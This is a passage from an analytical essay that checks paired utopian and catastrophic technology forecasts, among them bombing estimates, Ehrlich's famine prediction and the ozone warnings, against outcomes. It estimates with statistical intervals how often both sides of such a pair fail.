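Riots broke out in Los Angeles, Detroit and other cities after 1964, partly because of unemployment in Black neighborhoods. But national unemployment was falling at the time, so the riots are poor evidence that cybernation was putting people out of work.

The label "possibly averted" does not fit the catastrophic forecast. Congress passed the tax cut before the committee wrote to Johnson, and the committee thought conventional measures would not be enough. If the tax cut prevented mass unemployment, the committee was wrong about what conventional measures could do.

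Both camps assumed that spending would not grow fast enough to employ the workers whom machines replaced. The optimists thought people would have all the goods they wanted, and the pessimists thought people without jobs could not buy them.

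## Aircraft, food supply and the ozone layer

People remember nuclear power, nanotechnology and Y2K partly for the bad forecasts about them. Choosing cases for that reason would make forecasters look worse than they usually are. Aircraft, food supply and the ozone layer provide a check on that bias, because in each case some forecasters were right about something important.

### Aircraft

In the 1920s Americans coined the phrase "the winged gospel" for their almost religious enthusiasm about flying. The historian Joseph Corn writes in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Winged Gospel* that believers expected aircraft to end war, promote equality and become as common as cars. They reasoned that fear of attack from the sky would stop anyone from starting a war. In 1915 the editor of Flying magazine called the First World War "the last great war in history" and predicted that aircraft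 would eliminate the national rivalries behind it in less than a decade. In 1930 the pilot Margery Brown argued that women who flew were becoming less likely to tolerate unequal treatment on the ground.

In 1933 Eugene Vidal, the head of the federal Bureau of Air Commerce, promised a small plane for $700, about the price of a Pontiac. Near the end of the Second World War, Ladies' Home Journal asked readers whether they expected to own an airplane. Corn told Gerber in *The best books on Aviation History* that, as he recalled, 30-odd percent said yes. Fewer than 1 percent of people ever owned one.

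The British, who lived within range of foreign bombers, were more afraid. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister and former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He argued that defenders would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of cloud and fog to find the aircraft (Hansard, 1932). He said the next war would wipe out European civilization, and that air power would do more than any other force to destroy it.

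Baldwin and the believers in an age of peace agreed that nobody could stop an air attack. The believers thought fear of such an attack would prevent war, while Baldwin thought it was more likely to make countries arm. Winston Churchill agreed with Baldwin in March 1933 that air power might end either war or civilization, according to the newspaper report *Discussion in the House of Commons*.

In 1924 the British Air Staff, which planned for the Royal Air Force, settled on an estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs. Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of his official history, traces the figure to 18 German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. In 1937 a government committee assumed a 60-day attack and estimated 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured, according to Titmuss's *The Expected Consequences*. Officials considered mass burials, and psychiatrists warned that mental casualties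 might outnumber physical ones by three to one. The planning figures were worst cases, not forecasts, though Titmuss observes that officials sometimes came to accept such possibilities as facts.

| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| British civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | 60,595 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50–72 | 15–20 in large cities |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |
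| People made homeless | Hardly considered | 2.25 million by June 1941 |

The death toll comes from an appendix to the same history, *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, and the other outcomes come from Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress*. At 50 casualties per ton, the 1937 estimate implies about 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped roughly twice that on Britain during the war and killed a tenth as many people as the estimate predicted. The planners therefore misjudged both the deaths per ton and the speed of the attack. Their figures imply that each ton would kill about 17 people, but in night raids on large cities a ton killed four or five, and many bombs fell where few people lived. The historian Brett Holman calculates in Airminded's *Repost* (2008) that the expected attack would have been about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the real one.

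Shelters and evacuation saved some lives. Radar, which British engineers developed after Baldwin's speech, also saved lives by helping fighters inflict losses too heavy for the Germans to sustain in daylight raids. Day raids caused about 50 percent more casualties per ton of bombs than night raids. The label "possibly averted" therefore fits part of the official estimate, but it does little to support Baldwin's claim that no power on earth could protect people from bombing.

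Other countries suffered far more. In 1943 British bombers killed about 37,000 people in Hamburg, according to The Spectator's *The Bombing War by Richard Overy* (2013). On the night of March 9, 1945, American bombers dropped 1,667 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) put the number of killed and injured at about 185,000. That is 111 casualties per ton, more than twice the British multiplier. In August a single atomic bomb killed people in Hiroshima in numbers the survey estimated at 60,000 to 70,000, and a later estimate quoted in *The Blitz* put at 90,000 to 140,000.

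Tokyo was exceptional, however. By the survey's figures, bombing caused about five casualties per ton in Japan, including those from both atomic bombs, and fewer than one per ton in Germany. Dickinson (2019), reviewing Overy's history, writes that bombing killed more than 600,000 civilians across Europe. British planners had expected it to kill about that many people in Britain in two months.

Baldwin was right about the kind of harm, since air forces did burn cities and kill enormous numbers of civilians, but he overestimated its scale and effects. German workers mostly kept working, and trains were running through Hiroshima two days after the bomb. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* likewise says the forecasters foresaw terror bombing but greatly overestimated its strategic effects. Nuclear weapons later made it more plausible that a war could end civilization, but Baldwin's forecast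 was about the next war, which Europe survived.

On the strict reading, Baldwin's forecast failed, but the hopes for peace and equality from his own decade had no deadline. The 1915 forecast had one and did not come true in time, but it was made 17 years before his speech, too early to pair fairly with it. On the lenient reading, the catastrophic forecast was partly right and the utopian one failed. Corn judges that none of the gospel's promises had come true by 1950. Nuclear deterrence may be a late version of the hope that fear would prevent war, but it depends on a different weapon and has not stopped states from fighting. Both camps assumed that air attack would be irresistible and decisive.

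### Food supply

In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his book *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s despite any emergency programs, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions extended the forecast into the 1980s.

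Critics also quote predictions that Ehrlich made less firmly. *What we got wrong*, a brief from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), says he expected England to disappear by 2000 and American life expectancy to fall to 42 by 1980. The England remark was an even-money bet, and the life expectancy figure comes from a fictional history of the future that he published in 1969. The famine forecast is the one to assess, because he stated it without qualification and gave a date.

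Plant breeders had already developed the crops that would prove him wrong. Fertilizer makes wheat produce heavier heads of grain, but tall plants then fall over before harvest. In Mexico, the American agronomist Norman Borlaug bred wheat with short, stiff stems that could carry the extra weight. India imported 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. In his 1970 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, Borlaug said the new crops had given humanity "a breathing space" and could provide enough food for three decades, but that population growth also had to slow.

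At the 1974 World Food Conference, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed that within a decade no child should go to bed hungry. The economist Julian Simon argued in 1981 that resources would not run out in any meaningful sense, because scarcity raises prices and people respond by finding more, using less or inventing substitutes. He later predicted that most of humanity would reach or pass the Western living standards of his day within a century or two.

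Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s and probably one or two million in the 1980s, about a hundredth of what Ehrlich forecast. The world's annual death rate fell from about 13 per 1,000 people in the late 1960s to about 10 in the 1980s. Since 1968, the food available per person has risen from around 2,400 kilocalories a day to more than 2,900, while the population has more than doubled. Farmers therefore produce nearly three times as much food energy as they did then.

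Many of the famines that did occur had causes other than a lack of food. According to EUISS, war causes famine more often than overpopulation does. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when famine killed up to 1.5 million people, than in the years before or after. Floods had cost farm laborers their wages just as the price of rice rose. Sub-Saharan Africa came closer to what Ehrlich expected, since food production per person fell there during the 1970s and 1980s, but its worst famines came with wars or harmful government policies.

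In 1990 Ehrlich and his wife Anne argued that at least 200 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. Malnutrition does kill many more people than famines, mostly young children left too weak to survive infections. But it was already doing so in 1968, and Ehrlich had predicted much worse. The falling death rate is good evidence that this did not happen.

The best-known contest between the two men was about metals. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that any raw materials Ehrlich chose would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent a check for $576.07.

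Simon was also lucky, because metal prices were high in 1980 and a recession soon followed. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60 percent of the time. The original bet is therefore weak evidence that raw materials always get cheaper, and it is not evidence about famine. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a new bet on 15 trends, including the amount of rice and wheat grown per person. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself.

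Ehrlich's forecast failed on both the strict and the lenient reading. It does not count as "possibly averted", because India had bought the new seed before his book appeared and he had said that emergency programs would fail. The utopian forecast is harder to score on the strict reading. Kissinger's deadline passed during a famine in Ethiopia, but he had set a goal rather than made a forecast, and the centuries covered by Simon's forecast have barely begun. On the lenient reading, the optimists were partly right, since food became much more plentiful, but about 670 million people were still undernourished in 2024.

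The two forecasts are also only loosely paired. Ehrlich feared population growth and thought the new crops would do too little. Both camps expected the population to grow quickly, and it did. A 1963 United Nations projection almost exactly matched the six billion people alive in 2000. The camps disagreed about whether harvests could keep up, so their forecasts were unlikely to fail together.

### The ozone layer

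Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Two years later he inhaled the gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

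In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air far out over the Atlantic and found that nearly all the gas ever released was still there. He wrote in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where it would eventually go. In June 1974 they answered in the journal Nature that it would drift up to the stratosphere, more than ten kilometers above the ground. Ultraviolet light there would break the molecules apart and release chlorine atoms, which would attack ozone, the form of oxygen that shields living things from most of that light:

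- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom (Cl) is free again after the second step, so it can repeat the process perhaps 100,000 times. Molina and Rowland soon estimated that continued production at the current rate would eventually destroy 7 to 13 percent of the ozone layer. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground, causing skin cancer and damaging crops. The loss would last for generations because CFCs stay in the air for decades or longer.

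Producers called the theory unproven, though the largest, DuPont, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. By 1976 instruments on balloons had found CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO), which the first reaction produces, in the stratosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

The size of the effect remained uncertain. As chemists measured more reaction rates, the US National Academy of Sciences revised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 7 percent in 1976 to 16 percent in 1979, then to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. By 1984, someone who followed only these estimates would have become less worried.

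In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted the ozone hole. The American chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues suggested that thin ice clouds, which form only in extreme cold, were turning chlorine into a more destructive form. In September 1987 instruments on a research plane flying into the hole measured a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide exactly where ozone dropped.

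Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that same month, two weeks before NASA announced the results from the plane. The first version only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 1999, although EUISS describes the treaty as a ban. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990. Companies invented the substitutes for CFCs, but most had little reason to sell them before governments restricted CFCs. Palladium nevertheless cites the replacement of CFCs as an example of the normal operation of industry solving its own problems. The early substitutes also did some damage to ozone, and many later ones are strong greenhouse gases.

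Every country shares the same atmosphere, so scientists cannot compare places that acted with places that did not, as they could for Y2K, and they use models instead. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had grown by 3 percent a year. By 2065, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone, and people in cities such as Washington could get sunburned in five minutes. The simulation assumes that nobody would react for 80 years, which is hard to believe. A shorter simulation, published in 2015 by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues, is more convincing. They used recorded weather up to 2013 and found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger by then, and the Arctic would have had its own hole in 2011.

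Measurements support the models. Chlorine in the stratosphere has declined since the late 1990s, and the Antarctic hole has begun to shrink. The United Nations' scientific panel expects it to close around 2066.

Ozone is not a true pair, because the people who welcomed CFCs promised safe refrigerators, not the end of a basic human limit. Midgley was also right that CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. Molina and Rowland's warning assumed continued production, which governments stopped, so the eventual loss they forecast can't be judged on the strict reading. On the lenient reading they were right, since CFCs destroyed ozone in the way they described, and over Antarctica much faster than expected. Of all the forecasts here, theirs best fits the label "possibly averted". Lovelock's claim, which played down the danger, was the one that proved wrong.

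### What the accurate forecasters had measured

Borlaug had grown his wheat in test plots for years before he made promises about it, and each harvest in India and Pakistan was a new test. Molina and Rowland relied on laboratory reaction rates and Lovelock's air samples. Their theory also implied that the stratosphere would contain chlorine monoxide, which other scientists could check within two years. If balloon measurements had found none, the warning would have been in serious doubt long before the predicted damage was due.

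Ehrlich's forecast could be checked in a similar way. India's record wheat harvest in 1968, the year his book came out, was early evidence against it, but he kept the predicted famines in later editions and extended the deadline.

The British planners' precise numbers rested on hardly any measurements. The Air Staff took its multiplier of 50 casualties per ton of bombs from the First World War raids on London. The figure for Britain as a whole in that war was 16, close to what large cities experienced in 1940 and 1941. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from, and the government had been unwilling to pay for research on what bombs did. In 1938 officials raised the multiplier to 72 based on reports from Barcelona, where 42 tons of bombs had caused about 3,000 casualties.

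## How often both forecasts failed

Seven of the nine cases pair a utopian forecast with a catastrophic one. The other two, Y2K and the ozone layer, had no utopian forecast and are at the bottom of the table.

| Case | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Both failed | Both partly right |
| Recombinant DNA | Undated | Utopian partly right, catastrophic failed |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Both failed | Both failed so far |
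| Early internet | Both failed | Both partly right |
| 1960s automation | Both failed | Both failed |
| Aircraft | Catastrophic failed, utopian undated | Catastrophic partly right, utopian failed |
| Food supply | Catastrophic failed, utopian not yet due | Utopian partly right, catastrophic failed |
| Y2K (not a pair) | Catastrophic failed | Catastrophic failed |
| Ozone layer (not a pair) | Catastrophic untestable | Catastrophic right |

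Only four pairs can be fully judged on the strict reading, and both forecasts failed in all four. On the lenient reading, both failed in two of seven pairs (29 percent), nanotechnology and automation, and the catastrophic forecast can't be excused as "possibly averted" in either case. In the other five pairs, at least one forecast was partly right, but no forecast in any of the seven has fully come true yet.

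On the strict reading, neither France's reactors nor the Chernobyl accident changes the verdict on the nuclear forecasts. The lenient figure is more useful because it separates forecasts that were partly right from those that were entirely wrong.

If the hope for a simpler society after the collapse counted as Y2K's utopian half, the lenient figure would rise to 38 percent, with both forecasts failing in three of eight pairs. Food supply is only loosely a pair, and leaving out both it and Y2K gives two of six, or 33 percent.

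The count does not show that the two kinds of forecast tend to fail together. On the lenient reading, three of the seven utopian forecasts and four of the seven catastrophic ones failed. If those failures were unrelated, we would expect both forecasts to fail in about 24 percent of pairs (3/7 × 4/7), or 1.7 of the seven, and both actually failed in two.

### The uncertainty in so small a count

If both forecasts fail at some true rate *p* in pairs like these, a 95 percent interval contains the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with the count. Under the strict reading, the count is four joint failures in four pairs, which has a probability of *p*⁴. That probability falls to 2.5 percent when *p* is about 0.40, so the interval runs from 40 to 100 percent.

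The lenient interval has two ends to find. At the lower end, two or more joint failures in seven pairs would be a 2.5 percent fluke:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁷ − 7*p*(1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.04.

At the upper end, two or fewer would be the fluke:

(1 − *p*)⁷ + 7*p*(1 − *p*)⁶ + 21*p*²(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.71.

| | Strict: both failed | 95% interval | Lenient: both failed | 95% interval |
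|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Y2K | 4 of 4 (100%) | 40–100% | 2 of 7 (29%) | 4–71% |
| With Y2K | 5 of 5 (100%) | 48–100% | 3 of 8 (38%) | 9–76% |

The lenient interval is so wide that joint failure could be rare or the usual result. More cases would narrow it, but slowly. If someone scored 70 pairs and found the same share of joint failures (20), the interval would still run from about 18 to 41 percent.

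These intervals also assume a random sample of all paired forecasts, but the cases were not chosen at random. Adding more cases chosen the same way would not remove the selection bias.

### Three biases in the count

Joint failure looks more common than it was because people remember forecasts that failed spectacularly better than those that succeeded. In 1801 Edward Jenner, who had developed the smallpox vaccine, predicted that vaccination would wipe out the disease, while some doctors warned that matter from cows would give people new illnesses. Jenner was right, although eradication took until 1980. Few people would think of smallpox vaccination as a case of rival forecasts, because one side won so completely.

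The test cases were meant to correct for the bias toward technologies remembered for bad forecasts. Among the five pairs that people remember partly for that reason, both sides failed in two on the lenient reading. Both sides did not fail in either aircraft or food supply, which were included because someone got something important right. The bias would produce this difference, but two cases are too few to measure it, and choosing cases for their successes introduces the opposite bias.

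Forecasts without dates cannot fail on the strict reading, so vague forecasts lower the number of failures counted. Recombinant DNA and aircraft were left out of the strict count for this reason. The effect on the percentage is less obvious, because those pairs also drop out of the total. If one forecast in each pair had come true, the strict share would be four of six, or 67 percent. If all the forecasts in both pairs had failed, it would be six of six.

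The last bias concerns catastrophes that leave no survivors. If 100 planets each ran a one-in-five risk of destroying themselves with some new technology, about 20 would do so. Historians on the other 80 would report that every forecast of the end of the world had failed, and any survivors would report the same if 90 planets had perished. Survivors find no extinction in their own history, whatever the risk was, so the historical record makes forecasts of extinction look worse than they were and joint failure look too common.

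This bias matters less for the seven pairs than for a reference class made up only of extinction forecasts, where it would be severe. Mass unemployment, famine, bombing and reactor accidents all leave many survivors who can write about them. Drexler's grey goo would not, but nobody built the machine that could have released it, so luck does not explain why humanity escaped it. A dangerous technology would also usually cause smaller disasters before one that killed everyone, and historians could count those.

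### Large samples of technology forecasts

Several researchers have scored dozens or hundreds of technology forecasts, but they scored each one separately, not in pairs. Most of these forecasts were about whether a device would exist by some date, not whether its effects would be utopian or catastrophic.

The largest of these efforts was a project for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts at the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, first checked 310 forecasts. For a 2012 extension, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 government, industry and university documents and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence.

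*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) looked at nine features of a forecast, such as its field and where it was published. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while forecasts based on numerical trends were best at predicting when.

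*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives success rates of 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14 percent for longer ones. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2010 succeeded if the event occurred between 2004 and 2016. The forecast would count as a failure if the technology arrived in 2003.

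Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. The low figure for long-range forecasts therefore doesn't mean that 86 percent of the predicted technologies never came, or that forecasters were usually too excited. They also discarded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so their figure doesn't cover how far ahead many utopian and catastrophic forecasts look.

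Kahn and Wiener, whose forecasts of working hours appear in the automation case, also listed 100 innovations in 1967 that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright reported that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with 50 percent or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright suggested that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and better by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

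The futurist Andy Hines was surprised by the low score, since he and his colleagues had found about 67 percent of their own forecasts accurate. He graded the 100 innovations again and decided that 49 percent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. Counting the near misses would have raised the score to 74 percent.

Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about military technology were much more accurate. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 for wrong to 1 for entirely true. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

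Their rules explain much of the difference from 14 percent. They left out vague forecasts and works without a clear date. A technology counted if, by 2020, a finished system had passed its tests anywhere in the developed world, was on sale, or was in experimental use. It did not have to be common or have changed how anyone fought, and it could arrive early. They also calculated a more generous figure of 89 percent by counting every forecast that pointed to research that was still active and promising, even if the system did not exist. Drexler might also pass by that standard.

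Two statements in their list nearly contradict each other. One author predicted that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, while others expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy another aircraft. But the optimists and the skeptic disagreed about whether laser weapons would arrive, and neither side said that lasers would save or end civilization.

Kott and Perconti also describe a small study of mental health care. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would occur and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in 20.

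Famous futurists did far worse than any of these groups. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed futurists from Wikipedia's list whose predictions were old enough to check. Luu judged 10 percent of Patrick Dixon's predictions correct, 7 percent of Ray Kurzweil's and 3 percent of Michio Kaku's. Several others, including Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, were mostly too vague for Luu to calculate a percentage.

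Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 percent, but Luu checked the list they cite and scored him at 7 percent. A gap that large is a reason to be wary of any score that comes from one judge, including Luu's. For contrast, Luu also scored a few people with good records, such as the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 percent. But Luu chose them from memory, and Caplan mostly made cautious bets against other people's bad predictions. The futurists who applied one big idea to everything did badly whether or not the idea was sound. Luu's examples include a coming environmental doomsday and near-infinite wealth from economic growth.

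If a utopian and a catastrophic forecast cannot both come true in full, the share of pairs in which both fail is 100 percent minus the sum of their success rates. The table shows this share for each sample, assuming that both kinds of forecast succeeded as often as the forecasts in that sample.

| Sample | Success rate | Both would fail in |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years | 38–39% | 22–24% of pairs |
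| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more | 14% | 72% |
| Kahn and Wiener's list, scored by Hines | 49% | 2% |
| Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts, scored by Albright's panel | About 80% | Impossible |
| Kott and Perconti | 76% | Impossible |
| Kurzweil, scored by Luu | 7% | 86% |

In the table, "impossible" marks samples whose success rates cannot hold for both forecasts in a pair, because two forecasts that exclude each other cannot each come true three-quarters of the time. Sweeping forecasts should do worse than any ordinary sample, since the technology has to arrive and then have enormous effects of the predicted kind. The closest match in the table is the long-range figure from Fye and colleagues, which implies that both forecasts would fail in about 72 percent of pairs on a fairly strict reading.

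Even that figure needs caution, because Muehlhauser, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined the studies by Fye, Albright, Kott and Perconti and the mental health researchers, among others, and found them inadequate.

### Tetlock's boomsters and doomsters

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which began in the 1980s, is the only large one to describe people resembling the two camps. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and collected 82,361 forecasts from them over nearly two decades (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Other accounts give about 28,000 forecasts, apparently because they count each question once instead of counting each possible answer.

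A typical question had three possible answers. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. Experts assigned a probability to each answer, and Tetlock compared these probabilities with what happened. He also compared the experts with simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and with an imaginary chimpanzee that gave every answer one chance in three.

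The experts barely beat random guessing, and simple rules beat the experts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90 percent sure of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time. Collins reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who said random guessing looked better than it should have because the questions were hard and the possible answers excluded absurd ones, such as growth of a million percent. This is a fair defense of expertise in general, but it doesn't account for the experts' losing to simple rules, which were tested on the same questions.

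How forecasters thought best separated the good ones from the bad. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one theory hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas foxes. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes a passage from his later book about two kinds of hedgehog, environmental "doomsters" who thought the world was running out of everything and "boomsters" who thought people could find cheap substitutes for everything. Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon had made much the same two arguments about food and metals. Both kinds were in the less accurate group, which did no better than random guessing and did worse on longer-range questions.

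In the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) reported that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists. Hedgehogs were sometimes right about remote possibilities that others dismissed, such as civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but they also predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing countries.

Hedgehogs were slow to change their minds when events went against them. Collins notes that they revised their views only 19 percent as much as their own earlier probabilities required, while foxes revised theirs 59 percent as much. Many hedgehogs told Tetlock to wait, because the long-term trend would prove them right, but Collins points out that they believed in different trends, and only a few of these could be real. Anyone could use the same reply to defend every undated forecast in the nine cases.

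Tetlock did not publish how often a boomster and a doomster were both wrong about the same thing. His study also covered politics and economics, mostly over much shorter periods than those of the nine cases. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because the hedgehogs' more extreme mistakes partly cancelled out. Two people can therefore both be badly wrong while the midpoint between their forecasts is a reasonable estimate.

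### Alleged false alarms

The best-known count in the literature on warnings makes them look far more reliable. For a 2001 volume on early warnings, the European Environment Agency, an EU body, asked industry for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but found none it thought suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentioned Y2K as a possibility for later study.

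In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk was not real. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

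| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated the activity | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

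The swine flu scare was one of four confirmed false alarms. In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them later died. The American government set out to vaccinate 200 million people and reached 40 million. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination program led to some deaths. The other three concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize.

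Among the 32 cases with a clear answer, either a real risk or a false alarm, four were false alarms, or one in eight. Those four were 4.5 percent of all 88 cases, but that total includes another 32 in which the evidence was unsettled, so nobody yet knew whether the warning was false. A warning can also be false even if no government acted on it. The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism was wrong, though no government banned the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were equally baseless, which is doubtful, 15 of 43 warnings would have been false, or 35 percent.

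The review's main critic, Cox (2007), went further in *Regulatory False Positives*, arguing that the criteria in an earlier version could classify even nonexistent risks as real. He objected, for example, that the reviewers had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently but maintain that genuine false alarms are few.

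Critics had picked these 88 warnings because they thought them false, so the sample leaves out warnings that everyone accepts. Including those would lower the share of false alarms. But the standard for a "real risk" was low. Acid rain counted as one because it had harmed certain sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known damage. A forecast that acid rain would destroy the forests would have failed. The review is evidence that alarms about particular chemicals and products often point to some real risk, but it contains almost nothing about forecasts of mass death or social collapse.

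### Which number to use, and for what

The seven pairs support an estimate only for well-known, opposed and sweeping forecasts about a technology, made between the 1920s and the early 2000s. On the strict reading, the count alone supports the conclusion that both forecasts failed in at least 40 percent of such pairs. The long-range forecasts scored by Fye and colleagues suggest a rate nearer 70 percent, so it is reasonable to say that both forecasts usually failed as stated.

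On the lenient reading, the best single estimate is two in seven, or about 29 percent. The true rate is more likely lower than higher, because failed pairs are easier to remember and no one would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone. But the interval extends to 71 percent, so seven cases are too few to rule out that both sides fail outright half the time.

Neither figure applies to forecasts that a particular device will exist by a particular year. In the larger samples, the success rate of those forecasts ranged from 14 to 80 percent, depending on the field, how far ahead the forecasts looked and how lenient the judges were. The figures also don't apply to warnings about a single product or chemical, or to forecasts of human extinction. Anyone alive to check an extinction forecast would find that it had not come true, whether the risk had been low or high.

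## Whether the two camps shared the same mistaken assumptions

In nanotechnology, optimists and pessimists were both counting on a machine that nobody built. If other pairs failed in the same way, what the two camps agreed on mattered more than what they argued about. The claim is an argument in which A stands for the shared premise:

1. The utopian forecast could come true only if A was true.
2. The catastrophic forecast could come true only if A was true.
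3. A was false.
4. So both forecasts failed.

The conclusion follows from the first three lines, but each of those lines is a factual claim that could be wrong. For nanotechnology, A is the claim that engineers would build a general-purpose assembler within a few decades, and all three lines have held so far. For the early internet, it is hard to find any false premise that both forecasts needed.

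### A model with one shared premise

Suppose that A has a 30 percent chance of being true. If it is true, utopia has a 40 percent chance, catastrophe has a 30 percent chance, and the remaining 30 percent is for something in between. Utopia and catastrophe cannot both happen. Then:

- chance of utopia = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- chance of catastrophe = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- chance that both forecasts fail = 1 − 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.79

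A is false in 70 of every 79 double failures (89 percent). In those cases, it made no difference which camp had the better argument about whether the technology would do good or harm.

A failure of both forecasts in 79 of 100 pairs does not prove that they shared an error. Two forecasts on unrelated subjects, one with a 12 percent chance of coming true and the other with a 9 percent chance, would both fail with probability 0.88 × 0.91, or 0.80. This is slightly more often than the two forecasts in the model, and it happens because each forecast is unlikely to come true.

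The model's figure is lower because two effects nearly cancel. A shared premise makes the forecasts more likely to fail together, while the assumption that utopia and catastrophe cannot both happen makes this less likely. If the two outcomes were instead independent when A was true, both forecasts would fail 83 percent of the time.

Detecting the difference between 79 and 80 percent would take several thousand pairs, and there are only seven. A better test is to sort the pairs by whether A turned out to be true. In the model, both forecasts fail every time A is false, but only 30 percent of the time when A is true. If the forecasts didn't depend on A, both would fail equally often in the two groups. The test requires knowing why each forecast failed.

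### Two camps that are each 80 percent sure

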